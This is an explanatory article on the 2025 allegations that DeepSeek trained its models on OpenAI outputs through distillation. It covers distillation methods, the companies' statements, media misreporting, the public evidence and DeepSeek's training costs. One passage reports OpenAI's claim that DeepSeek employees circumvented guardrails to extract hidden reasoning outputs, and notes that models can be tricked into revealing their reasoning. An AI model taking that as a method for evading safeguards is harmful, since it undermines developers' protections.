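# The January 2025 allegations that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models

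## What did OpenAI, Microsoft and David Sacks allege in January 2025?

In late January 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, said it had seen signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, had trained AI models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Unnamed people told reporters that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had noticed a suspicious extraction of data in autumn 2024. Microsoft declined to comment and made no public allegation. David Sacks, President Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the strongest claim, telling a television interviewer that there was "substantial evidence" against DeepSeek. None of them published evidence that week.

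Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). AI developers commonly do this, often with their own models. The allegation was that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models as the teacher, without permission, to build a rival.

### DeepSeek, its models and OpenAI's terms

DeepSeek grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a general language model. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model learned to predict text by training on 14.8 trillion tokens. This produced DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek then turned this base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning (further training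 on chosen pairs of questions and answers) and reinforcement learning (in which a model tries answers and is rewarded for good ones).

V3 impressed people in the AI industry, but the wider panic came with DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, as GBH's *What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company upending the stock market?* (2025) noted. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. DeepSeek built it on V3-Base and reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, then the best-known reasoning model. DeepSeek also released R1-Zero, an experimental model trained from the same base by reinforcement learning with no worked examples.

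By then, investors had also read that training V3 cost only about $5.6 million. On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17%, a loss of $589 billion in market value. That figure comes from *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025), in which the Azerbaijani news agency Report reproduced a Financial Times article.

Anyone can download V3 and R1, but OpenAI's leading models stay on servers that OpenAI and its partners control. Outside developers reach them through an API, a paid programming interface that accepts queries and returns answers. The API is the main way developers and business customers buy OpenAI's services, according to Reuters' *Microsoft probing if DeepSeek-linked group improperly obtained OpenAI data, Bloomberg News reports* (2025). The terms of service that customers accept forbid them to "use output to develop models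 that compete with OpenAI", according to a clause quoted by the Financial Times.

The clause restricts a purpose and does not mention distillation. Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) explained that a developer who distils an OpenAI model to improve its own application can be within the rules. Some coverage was less precise, including *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?*, an Associated Press story by O'Brien and Chan (2025), which said that the terms ban the technique itself.

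### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. The classic form of distillation uses all of those probabilities. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) proposed running the teacher model on a set of inputs, recording its full probability distribution for each, and adjusting the student model until its distribution matches.

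Much of the value lies in the probabilities that the teacher assigns to wrong answers. The researchers gave the example of an image of a BMW, which a good classifier gives a very small chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. A student that copies those ratios learns which things resemble each other. Because the probabilities are so close to zero, the researchers used a setting they called temperature to flatten the distributions during training. In a test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the flattened probabilities of a large network. The large network made 67.

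Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the idea to text, in their case machine translation. Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for an answer, $y_{<j}$ for the tokens before position $j$, $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{match}} = -\sum_{j}\sum_{k} q(k \mid x, y_{<j})\,\log p(k \mid x, y_{<j}),$$

where $k$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position.

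A customer of an API usually sees only the finished text, so $q$ is out of reach. The customer can still collect questions, save the teacher's answers, and train the student to raise the probability of each token of the teacher's answer $\hat{y}$, given the question and the earlier tokens:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{j} \log p(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j}).$$

This is the same loss as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that a model writes the answers instead of a human. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, reduces the method to the same two steps: the teacher generates text, and the student trains on it.

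Suppose the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is a single token. The teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02. The student starts at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

- With the full distribution, the loss is $-(0.90\ln 0.50 + 0.08\ln 0.30 + 0.02\ln 0.20) \approx 0.75$. Training pulls all three numbers towards the teacher's, so the student ends up rating Sydney four times as likely as Melbourne.
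- With text alone, the developer receives the word "Canberra" and the loss is $-\ln 0.50 \approx 0.69$. Training pushes Canberra towards 1, and the student learns nothing about how the two wrong cities compare.

Asking the same question a hundred times would recover some of the missing information, since about eight of the answers would be Sydney. Text-only distillation therefore tends to need a lot of text, which is one reason heavy traffic from an API account can arouse suspicion. This kind of distillation can also work very well. Kim and Rush found that student models trained on the teacher's sentences translated English into German better than students trained to match its word-by-word probabilities, and translated Thai into English about equally well.

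Distillation appeals to companies building chatbots mostly because it saves labour. OpenAI and its peers pay people to teach their models how a helpful answer sounds. Ritwik Gupta, a doctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that training on such a model's answers provides this human feedback step "for free", and that start-ups and academics do it very commonly. Customers could not copy o1's reasoning traces, which OpenAI hid from users. But in the Fortune article *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, Nolan (2025) wrote that the step-by-step character of o1's visible answers could still be enough to help train a rival.

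A teacher model can also help train a student without writing any of the text the student trains on. A developer can have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, or have it sort good training examples from bad ones. DeepSeek used its own V3 this way while building R1. For some problems, it gave V3 the reference answer and a model's attempt, and had V3 judge the attempt. OpenAI's clause could arguably cover this use too, because a grade is also an output.

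DeepSeek itself uses the word "distillation" for something else, which is easy to confuse with the allegations. Alongside R1, it released six smaller models, such as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. It made them by fine-tuning Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama models from Meta, which anyone may download, on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. R1 was the teacher for these models, whereas in the January allegations a DeepSeek model was the student and OpenAI's models were the teachers. The R1-Distill models show how much a student can gain from text alone. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 72.6% on the AIME, while the same Qwen base model scored only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

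### The claims of 28 and 29 January

Rumours that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models had circulated since the release of V3 in December, according to Nolan. They became news on Tuesday 28 January, when Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), updated the next day, cited people who asked for anonymity because the matter was confidential. They said Microsoft's security researchers had in the autumn seen "individuals they believe may be linked to DeepSeek" exfiltrating a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, and that Microsoft had notified OpenAI.

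The researchers only believed that there may have been a link. "Exfiltrating" usually means stealing data from inside a network, but an API returns answers to whoever sends queries, and Bloomberg's sources did not describe a break-in. They said that the activity could violate OpenAI's terms, or could mean that the group had tried to get around OpenAI's limits on how much data it could obtain. An earlier version of the article apparently said "remove" instead of "get around", judging by the passage in 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data*, which mocked OpenAI for objecting to its own methods. Autumn 2024 was before the release of both V3 and R1, so the data could have gone into either model, or into neither.

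Sacks spoke the same day on the Fox News programme "The Story". When asked whether intellectual property theft lay behind DeepSeek's rise, he replied, "Well, it's possible", according to The Nightly's *Trump’s crypto tsar says IP theft possible in DeepSeek’s shock rise*. He then described distillation as a student model asking a parent model millions of questions until it can mimic the parent's reasoning. In the remark that most outlets quoted, he said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had built its work by distilling OpenAI's models.

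Sacks said that theft was possible and, separately, that distillation was well evidenced, but he gave no evidence for either claim. Fox News' own account, *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, also reports his prediction that American companies would soon take steps against distillation, which would slow down "copycat models". In *DeepSeek suspected of ripping off OpenAI models*, Bicheno (2025) cautioned that a technology investor who also advises the government is far from a neutral source.

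On Wednesday 29 January, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation, which it suspected was DeepSeek's work. Bloomberg's earlier report had relied on unnamed people. A person with direct knowledge also told the Financial Times that in 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft had investigated accounts they believed to be DeepSeek's and had blocked them on suspicion of distillation. OpenAI told Fortune on the record that it had worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and had revoked access for the accounts involved, but it did not tie any account to DeepSeek.

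Nobody specified which OpenAI model DeepSeek had allegedly distilled, which DeepSeek model it had trained on the outputs, how much text it had used, or at what stage of training it had used it.

### OpenAI's two statements

OpenAI issued two written statements within about a day, and newspapers quoted them almost interchangeably. The first, sent to Fox News, Fortune, the Financial Times and others, did not name DeepSeek. In it, OpenAI said it knew that companies based in China, "and others", were "constantly trying to distill the models of leading US AI companies". OpenAI also mentioned its countermeasures, including choosing carefully which capabilities to include in released models, and said that working with the US government was critically important.

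In a second statement, OpenAI wrote that groups in China were actively trying to replicate advanced American models through methods including distillation, and that it was "aware of and reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". It promised to share information as it learned more. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims DeepSeek Took All of its Data Without Consent* (2025) names Liz Bourgeois as the spokeswoman who gave this statement to The New York Times.

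The second statement was more specific about the suspect but no more certain. In both statements, OpenAI claimed knowledge only about Chinese groups in general. It said it was still reviewing "indications" that DeepSeek "may" have distilled its models. The second statement also dropped the phrase "and others", which had acknowledged that companies outside China do the same thing.

An archived comparison of two versions of a Guardian article shows the switch from the first statement to the second. The first version quoted the first statement and noted that it did not refer to DeepSeek directly. About three hours later, the editors had inserted the second statement and changed the headline to *OpenAI ‘reviewing’ allegations that its AI models were used to make DeepSeek* (2025). The new headline is slightly inaccurate, because OpenAI had said it was reviewing "indications", which suggests its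 own findings rather than other people's allegations.

### From hedged claims to headlines

Other editors dropped the hedges from their headlines. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) quotes the second statement in full, including "may have". Yadav's *OpenAI Accuses DeepSeek of Knowledge Distillation* (2025), in the trade publication eWeek, had a headline that presented Sacks's phrase "Substantial Evidence" as OpenAI's. TechRadar's *OpenAI says DeepSeek used its models illegally* went furthest. Its full headline credited OpenAI with "evidence to prove it", but the story relied on the Financial Times article, in which the company claimed "some evidence" and the stated breach was of contract terms. PetaPixel's "All of its Data" matches nothing that OpenAI said.

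Some claims were also attributed to the wrong source. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek* attributed to the two companies what an unnamed person had told the Financial Times. Naomi Haefner, a management scholar at the University of St. Gallen, told reporters for the BBC's *OpenAI says Chinese rivals using its work for their AI apps* that OpenAI had stated its belief that DeepSeek may have misappropriated large amounts of data. The detail about large amounts came from Bloomberg's unnamed sources and appears in neither of OpenAI's statements. Bloomberg's article circulated in two nearly identical copies with different headlines. One used "Took", and the other, *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Improperly Obtained OpenAI Data* (2025), used "Improperly Obtained". Axios was among the more careful outlets and kept "may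 have" in its headline.

Readers could not check these allegations. Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Leeds, told Chadwick (2025), in *OpenAI says Chinese companies are trying to use US models*, that an outsider could not be sure whether the claim was true without OpenAI's internal data or inside knowledge of how DeepSeek had trained its model. OpenAI declined to give details of its evidence to the Financial Times or Fortune. Microsoft declined to comment to Bloomberg, the Financial Times and the Associated Press, and did not immediately reply to Fortune. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately answer Bloomberg or the Associated Press, and DeepSeek did not answer the Financial Times. The Associated Press sent its questions on 29 January, the first day of China's long Lunar New Year holiday.

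## What evidence is there that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs?

The most direct evidence would be OpenAI's account records, which OpenAI has described to Congress but has not published. Anyone can examine DeepSeek's models, and they resemble ChatGPT in some ways, but training on ordinary web pages could have caused the resemblance. DeepSeek has denied that R1 learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It has explained its training methods in some detail but has not released its training data.

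### What OpenAI told Congress

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates competition with China's ruling Communist Party, judged in its 16 April report that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its model. The committee relied heavily on American AI companies, which told it they had high confidence that DeepSeek had distilled their models, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

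OpenAI gave the most specific account. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* quotes a letter in which an unnamed OpenAI executive, describing the results of an internal review, wrote that DeepSeek employees had "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs". OpenAI also told the House committee that the employees had used its models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data. The Israeli news site CTech reported a related charge, that DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning from American models. SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025) reports that OpenAI said DeepSeek had probably also used open-source models.

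This went well beyond OpenAI's hedged statements in January. The claim about reasoning outputs is especially important because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, which is one of the main reasons to doubt that R1 could have copied them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that users can still sometimes trick American models into revealing their reasoning. But in the passage about reasoning outputs, the OpenAI executive wrote only that such outputs "can be used" for distillation, not that DeepSeek had trained R1 on them.

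Industry leaders also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had used aliases to buy "dozens" of accounts, CyberScoop reported. The accounts were for "leading U.S. AI models," so some may have been with OpenAI's competitors.

OpenAI sent the committee another memo on 12 February 2026. According to a Bloomberg article in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs. OpenAI's internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had gone through intermediaries to hide where their queries came from. OpenAI also alleged that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. In a passage quoted in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, OpenAI wrote that the code was meant to "obtain outputs for distillation".

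Bloomberg reported that the memo concerned DeepSeek's efforts to train the next generation of R1, so much of it is about conduct after DeepSeek released V3 and the original R1. The memo describes a continuing practice, which makes the earlier allegations more plausible, but it is weak evidence about how DeepSeek built those two models.

The memo is more accurately described as a set of new allegations than as "new evidence", the term used in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank. OpenAI did not publish account names, query logs or the volume of text taken, either with the memo or with its 2025 letter. In the same month as the memo, Anthropic reported over 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions on its own service, spread across DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies. Those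 figures concern Anthropic's Claude models, so they don't show how much text DeepSeek took from OpenAI.

Full logs would let an outside expert check how OpenAI had linked the accounts to DeepSeek, and whether the queries looked like an attempt to produce training data or like employees using ChatGPT for everyday work. But logs don't show what a customer does with the answers. To prove that DeepSeek trained on them, an investigator would also need DeepSeek's training data or testimony from someone who had worked on it.

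Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and now leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, was more confident about the wider practice. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, saw "strong evidence" that Chinese companies distil American models. But she relied on reports from the American companies themselves, and she thought it was unclear from public information how much distillation helps.

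### Why V3 called itself ChatGPT

Some of the evidence was public before OpenAI commented. On 27 December 2024, TechCrunch published an article by Kyle Wiggers reporting that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT. Many people took this as a sign of copying. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) argued that V3 did this so often because DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models on a large scale.

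A model can also call itself ChatGPT without its developer having deliberately trained it on OpenAI's outputs. Language models learn who made them from their training text, and by 2024 the web contained many ChatGPT conversations, as well as articles and forum posts quoting them. When a user asks a model trained on those pages what it is, "ChatGPT" is a likely answer. Developers usually correct this in fine-tuning by adding examples in which the model gives its real name, but the wrong name can survive if they add too few.

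V3's mistake is therefore good evidence that its training data contained text from or about ChatGPT, but weak evidence that DeepSeek collected that text through OpenAI's API. It is also little evidence of how much such text there was. Mahmood estimated in the same testimony that DeepSeek's original effort had probably produced only "a few thousand data samples", tiny beside the 14.8 trillion tokens of V3's pre-training. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can change how a model describes itself, so the mistake could occur without large-scale distillation.

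### Attempts to measure distillation

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), most of them at Chinese institutions, tried to turn such observations into a systematic test in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. They tested identity and similarity separately.

The identity test started with 50 prompts, which an automated tool kept rewriting in ways that might make a model drop its trained answers. The questions were about who had developed the model, where the company was based and so on. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, checked the replies against the facts. Under the "strict" score, a reply counted only if the model falsely claimed to be another known system.

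V3 made such false claims 25% of the time and R1 29%. V3 was among the three most suspicious models in the main comparison, along with two other Chinese models, GLM-4-Plus and Qwen-Max. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao made almost none. But the scores fell to 7% for V3 and 5% for R1 when the researchers counted only cases where the prompt contained no identity-related keywords. This suggests that many of the false claims came in response to leading prompts.

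The results for base models also favour the innocent explanation. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had not had assistant training, scored 29% on the strict measure, while the assistant version scored 8%. A small Qwen model scored 21% before assistant training and 0.1% after it. Lee and colleagues described the base models as more distilled, but acknowledged that pre-training data from the internet probably includes other models' outputs. V3's score of 25% could mean that DeepSeek did less than its competitors to teach its model a consistent identity.

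The test can also understate copying, as it did with Microsoft's Phi-4. Its developers openly trained it on GPT outputs, yet it did not get the highest identity score. It mostly said that Microsoft had made it, or Microsoft together with OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that the developers had carefully curated the relevant data. A company that copies a lot can therefore look less suspect on this test than one that only trains on the web. The researchers also warned that some of their prompts involved role-play or strong hints, and that models sometimes make things up.

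For the similarity test, Lee and colleagues gave the same questions to a range of models and had an AI judge compare the answers with those of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The judge considered style, logic and content, and scored each answer from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar). The researchers also calculated how many pairs of adjacent words the answers shared.

| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o, all questions | Similarity, mathematics only | Word-pair overlap |
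|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.24 | 4.31 | 0.269 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 | 4.13 | 0.220 |
| Phi-4 | 4.05 | 4.40 | 0.277 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 | 4.11 | 0.189 |
| Doubao-Pro-32k | 3.72 | 4.13 | 0.216 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 3.63 | 3.73 | 0.213 |

V3 looks suspicious in the first column. In mathematics, though, it is no closer to GPT-4o than Doubao is, and barely closer than Claude is. The researchers regarded both of those models as showing little distillation. V3's word-pair overlap is also close to Doubao's and Llama's. Phi-4 stands out in both mathematics and word-pair overlap.

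The result for R1 looks more incriminating but is hard to interpret. On mathematics questions, R1's answers scored 4.68 for similarity to those of o1-preview, an early version of o1, which was higher than the 4.50 for OpenAI's finished o1. But R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is known to have been trained on R1's outputs, scored only 3.77 for similarity to R1. R1's higher score may just mean that two strong models solve mathematics problems in similar ways.

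The method can detect the effect of fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data, its similarity score on one set of questions rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. But it is difficult to infer the cause of a high score from the score alone.

A cleaner experiment would be to train the same DeepSeek model twice, once with the suspected data and once without. CNAS considered this approach for Chinese models generally and found it impractical, because outsiders have neither the developers' training data nor the distilled text, and the training runs would now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It also noted that a model's pattern of strengths cannot show whether it was distilled. A model may do especially well at science and coding because of distillation or because its developer chose to focus on those skills.

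### DeepSeek's answer in Nature

DeepSeek responded to the central allegation in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a Nature news report reprinted by Scientific American.

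The researchers were more guarded about R1's base model, V3-Base. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's claim that it trained the model on "plain web pages and e-books", with no synthetic data (text generated by AI for training). In the *Nature* version, DeepSeek acknowledged that some of those web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, but said it had not intentionally included any in the last phase of pre-training. If this is right, V3-Base learned from some OpenAI outputs, but only as almost any model trained on the recent web would.

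Without DeepSeek's training data, outsiders cannot verify whether it trained on OpenAI's outputs. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which rates AI companies on their openness, scored DeepSeek 0 on disclosure of how it acquires data.

Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Nature that he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI examples. But he said other laboratories' attempts to replicate DeepSeek's method suggested that it was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Publications rarely let readers inspect the training data, so this endorsement is more limited than it may sound.

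### R1-Zero and the case that copying was unnecessary

Tunstall's argument holds only if reinforcement learning can produce strong reasoning without a teacher model's worked solutions. DeepSeek's best evidence that it can is R1-Zero, which had no worked examples to learn from.

As *DeepSeek-R1* explains, the model wrote 16 answers to each training question. For mathematics, a program checked whether the final result was correct. The training method then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

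$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which this example leaves out.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write the answers with positive values and less likely to write the others. The model wrote all 16 answers itself, so it doesn't imitate another model's solutions at any step of this process.

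During this training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek added several stages to R1's training, mainly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. The first stage used thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. Copied reasoning traces could have entered R1 through fine-tuning examples like these, but R1 scored only 1.9 percentage points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, at 79.8%.

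This is strong evidence that DeepSeek did not need o1's reasoning traces to match o1 at mathematics, especially since others have used the method successfully. It is weaker evidence about what DeepSeek did, because a company can copy outputs it doesn't need, perhaps to save time or to improve the model's writing.

R1-Zero also started with everything that V3-Base had learned. The quality of the base model seems to matter a great deal, since DeepSeek got a much lower score from reinforcement learning on the smaller Qwen base model. R1-Zero's success therefore doesn't rule out that OpenAI's outputs helped make V3-Base a good starting point. To judge whether they did, readers have to rely on DeepSeek's description of its pre-training data.

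### Fine-tuning data and grading

DeepSeek's denial to the referees, as Nature's reporter described it, concerned reasoning examples. To teach R1 to write, hold conversations and answer general questions, DeepSeek also reused part of V3's fine-tuning data. According to the V3 technical report, an earlier DeepSeek model, V2.5, generated the answers for such tasks and human annotators checked them. If DeepSeek had trained V2.5 on ChatGPT's answers, R1 could have inherited some of their qualities without copying a reasoning trace. There is no public evidence that this happened, but DeepSeek has not disclosed enough to rule it out.

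The denial also does not address OpenAI's allegation about grading and filtering, both of which CNAS counts as forms of distillation. In an article on the 2026 memo carried by the Pakistani newspaper The News, Reuters defined distillation as having an established model evaluate a newer model's answers.

DeepSeek says it graded R1-Zero's answers with fixed rules and avoided AI judges, because models can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. To teach R1 to be helpful, it says it had its own V3 model compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. DeepSeek does not appear to have responded publicly to the claim that its employees also used OpenAI's models to grade answers or clean data. The tests that Lee and colleagues designed would probably not detect this, since a student model that learns from grades still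 writes all its own text.

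## Does distillation undercut the $5.6 million training cost?

Distillation would not make the $5.6 million figure false. The figure is the cost of the computing time that DeepSeek says it used to train V3, and processing a sentence takes the same computing time whether ChatGPT or a person wrote it. Critics often conflated three claims: that DeepSeek made the figure up, that it omits most of DeepSeek's own spending, and that it omits what OpenAI spent on the models DeepSeek allegedly copied. The reported GPU-hours look realistic, and DeepSeek said that the figure excluded its research. Distillation matters mainly to the claim about OpenAI's spending, because a company that learns from a rival's model can do less data collection and research itself.

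### What the figure covers

DeepSeek calculated its training costs at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour (one graphics processor running for one hour). It used H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the costs for V3, and the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1* added those for R1 in September 2025.

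| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

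The V3 report says its total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to measure its effect.) R1's total also seems to leave out trial runs on a smaller model, for which DeepSeek used older A100 chips.

The $2 price is also an assumption. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used a range of $1.50 to $3 for similar chips, which would put V3's training at between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

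Many news reports attached the $5.6 million figure to the wrong model. Fortune (2025), for example, wrote that DeepSeek claimed to have made R1 in two months for under $6 million. DeepSeek had said this about V3 and had not yet published any cost for R1. When it did, some coverage left out the cost of the base model. The subheading of the Nature news report in Scientific American gave $300,000 as the cost of DeepSeek's "market-shaking" model, although the article explained that this was on top of about $6 million for the base model. Before rounding, the two costs add up to $5.87 million.

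### Are the GPU-hours believable?

Some critics suspected deliberate deception. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, said DeepSeek had "put out that number specifically to harm U.S. companies", according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar flags report questioning DeepSeek's cost of developing AI models*. But DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure in December, a month before the stock market reacted, and had listed the costs it excluded alongside it.

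Anyone can also check the number roughly. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training needed about

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}.$$

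Dividing by the reported pre-training time gives the speed of each chip:

$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{2{,}664{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds}} \approx 340 \text{ trillion operations a second}.$$

Denain and Wu put the H800's top speed at 1,513 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the work, and 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers. By their estimate, DeepSeek's chips would have run at about 23% of their 8-bit maximum. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* reached the same percentage and found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs. Denain and Wu assumed that H800s reach 15–35% of their top speed in other companies' pre-training.

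If anything, Epoch AI found the run surprisingly expensive. At full 8-bit speed, the chips could have done the arithmetic in about 600,000 GPU-hours. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network (8 out of 256, plus one that every token uses). Most of these parts are on different chips, so the chips spend a lot of time exchanging data.

A second check, in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), used general formulas for training cost and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Other developers have reported similar totals. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. The same paper puts the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, another Chinese reasoning model, at $530,000, so R1's $294,000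 isn't implausible either. Before DeepSeek disclosed the R1 figure, Epoch AI estimated about $1 million, partly because it guessed that the model wrote far more answers at each training step than it actually did.

These checks are limited because outsiders can measure V3's size but not how many tokens it trained on. If DeepSeek used many more than 14.8 trillion, the true cost was higher. Stanford's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* called the figure a "unilateral assertion" but said there was no substantive evidence against it.

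The calculation of the $5.6 million cost does not depend on where the training text came from. Distillation could only have helped indirectly, by giving DeepSeek better text and so a better model for the same number of GPU-hours.

### What DeepSeek spent beyond the final run

Sacks accused DeepSeek of distillation on 28 January. Three days later he objected to the $6 million figure for a different reason, writing on X that it was "highly misleading, as it excludes capex and R&D", Fox Business reported. Capex is capital expenditure, here mostly on chips and servers.

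Sacks was relying on the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its report *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100 and H800. It put the total capital cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and their operating cost at $944 million. The report compared the $6 million training figure to the price of a single component of a product. Multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving technique that V3 took from DeepSeek's earlier V2 model, had alone taken a team several months to develop.

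Sacks summarised this estimate as DeepSeek having spent over $1 billion on its computing cluster. His summary makes the estimate sound more certain than it is and omits that DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent, High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. V3's pre-training used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the estimated total, for less than two months.

It is equally misleading to compare V3's $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend on data centres, as many people did in January 2025. The companies also use those data centres to serve customers and run experiments. Stanford's analysis called the comparison neither fair nor direct.

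Companies that have disclosed more offer a better guide to the hidden research cost. Denain and Wu estimated the share of each company's research computing budget spent on final training runs. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024 and, in roughly the following year, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, a $5.6 million final run would correspond to about $25–58 million of research computing. This is only a rough illustration, since the shares cover all of a company's models, and the figure excludes salaries.

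### How unusual was V3's cost?

V3's low training cost would be a reason to suspect outside help if good engineering couldn't explain it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) credits the engineering, noting that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips, 11 times as many as V3, and performed no better. Most of this gap arises because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times V3's 37 billion, and the two models trained on roughly the same amount of text. DeepSeek saved the computing time through V3's architecture, which anyone who downloads the model can inspect.

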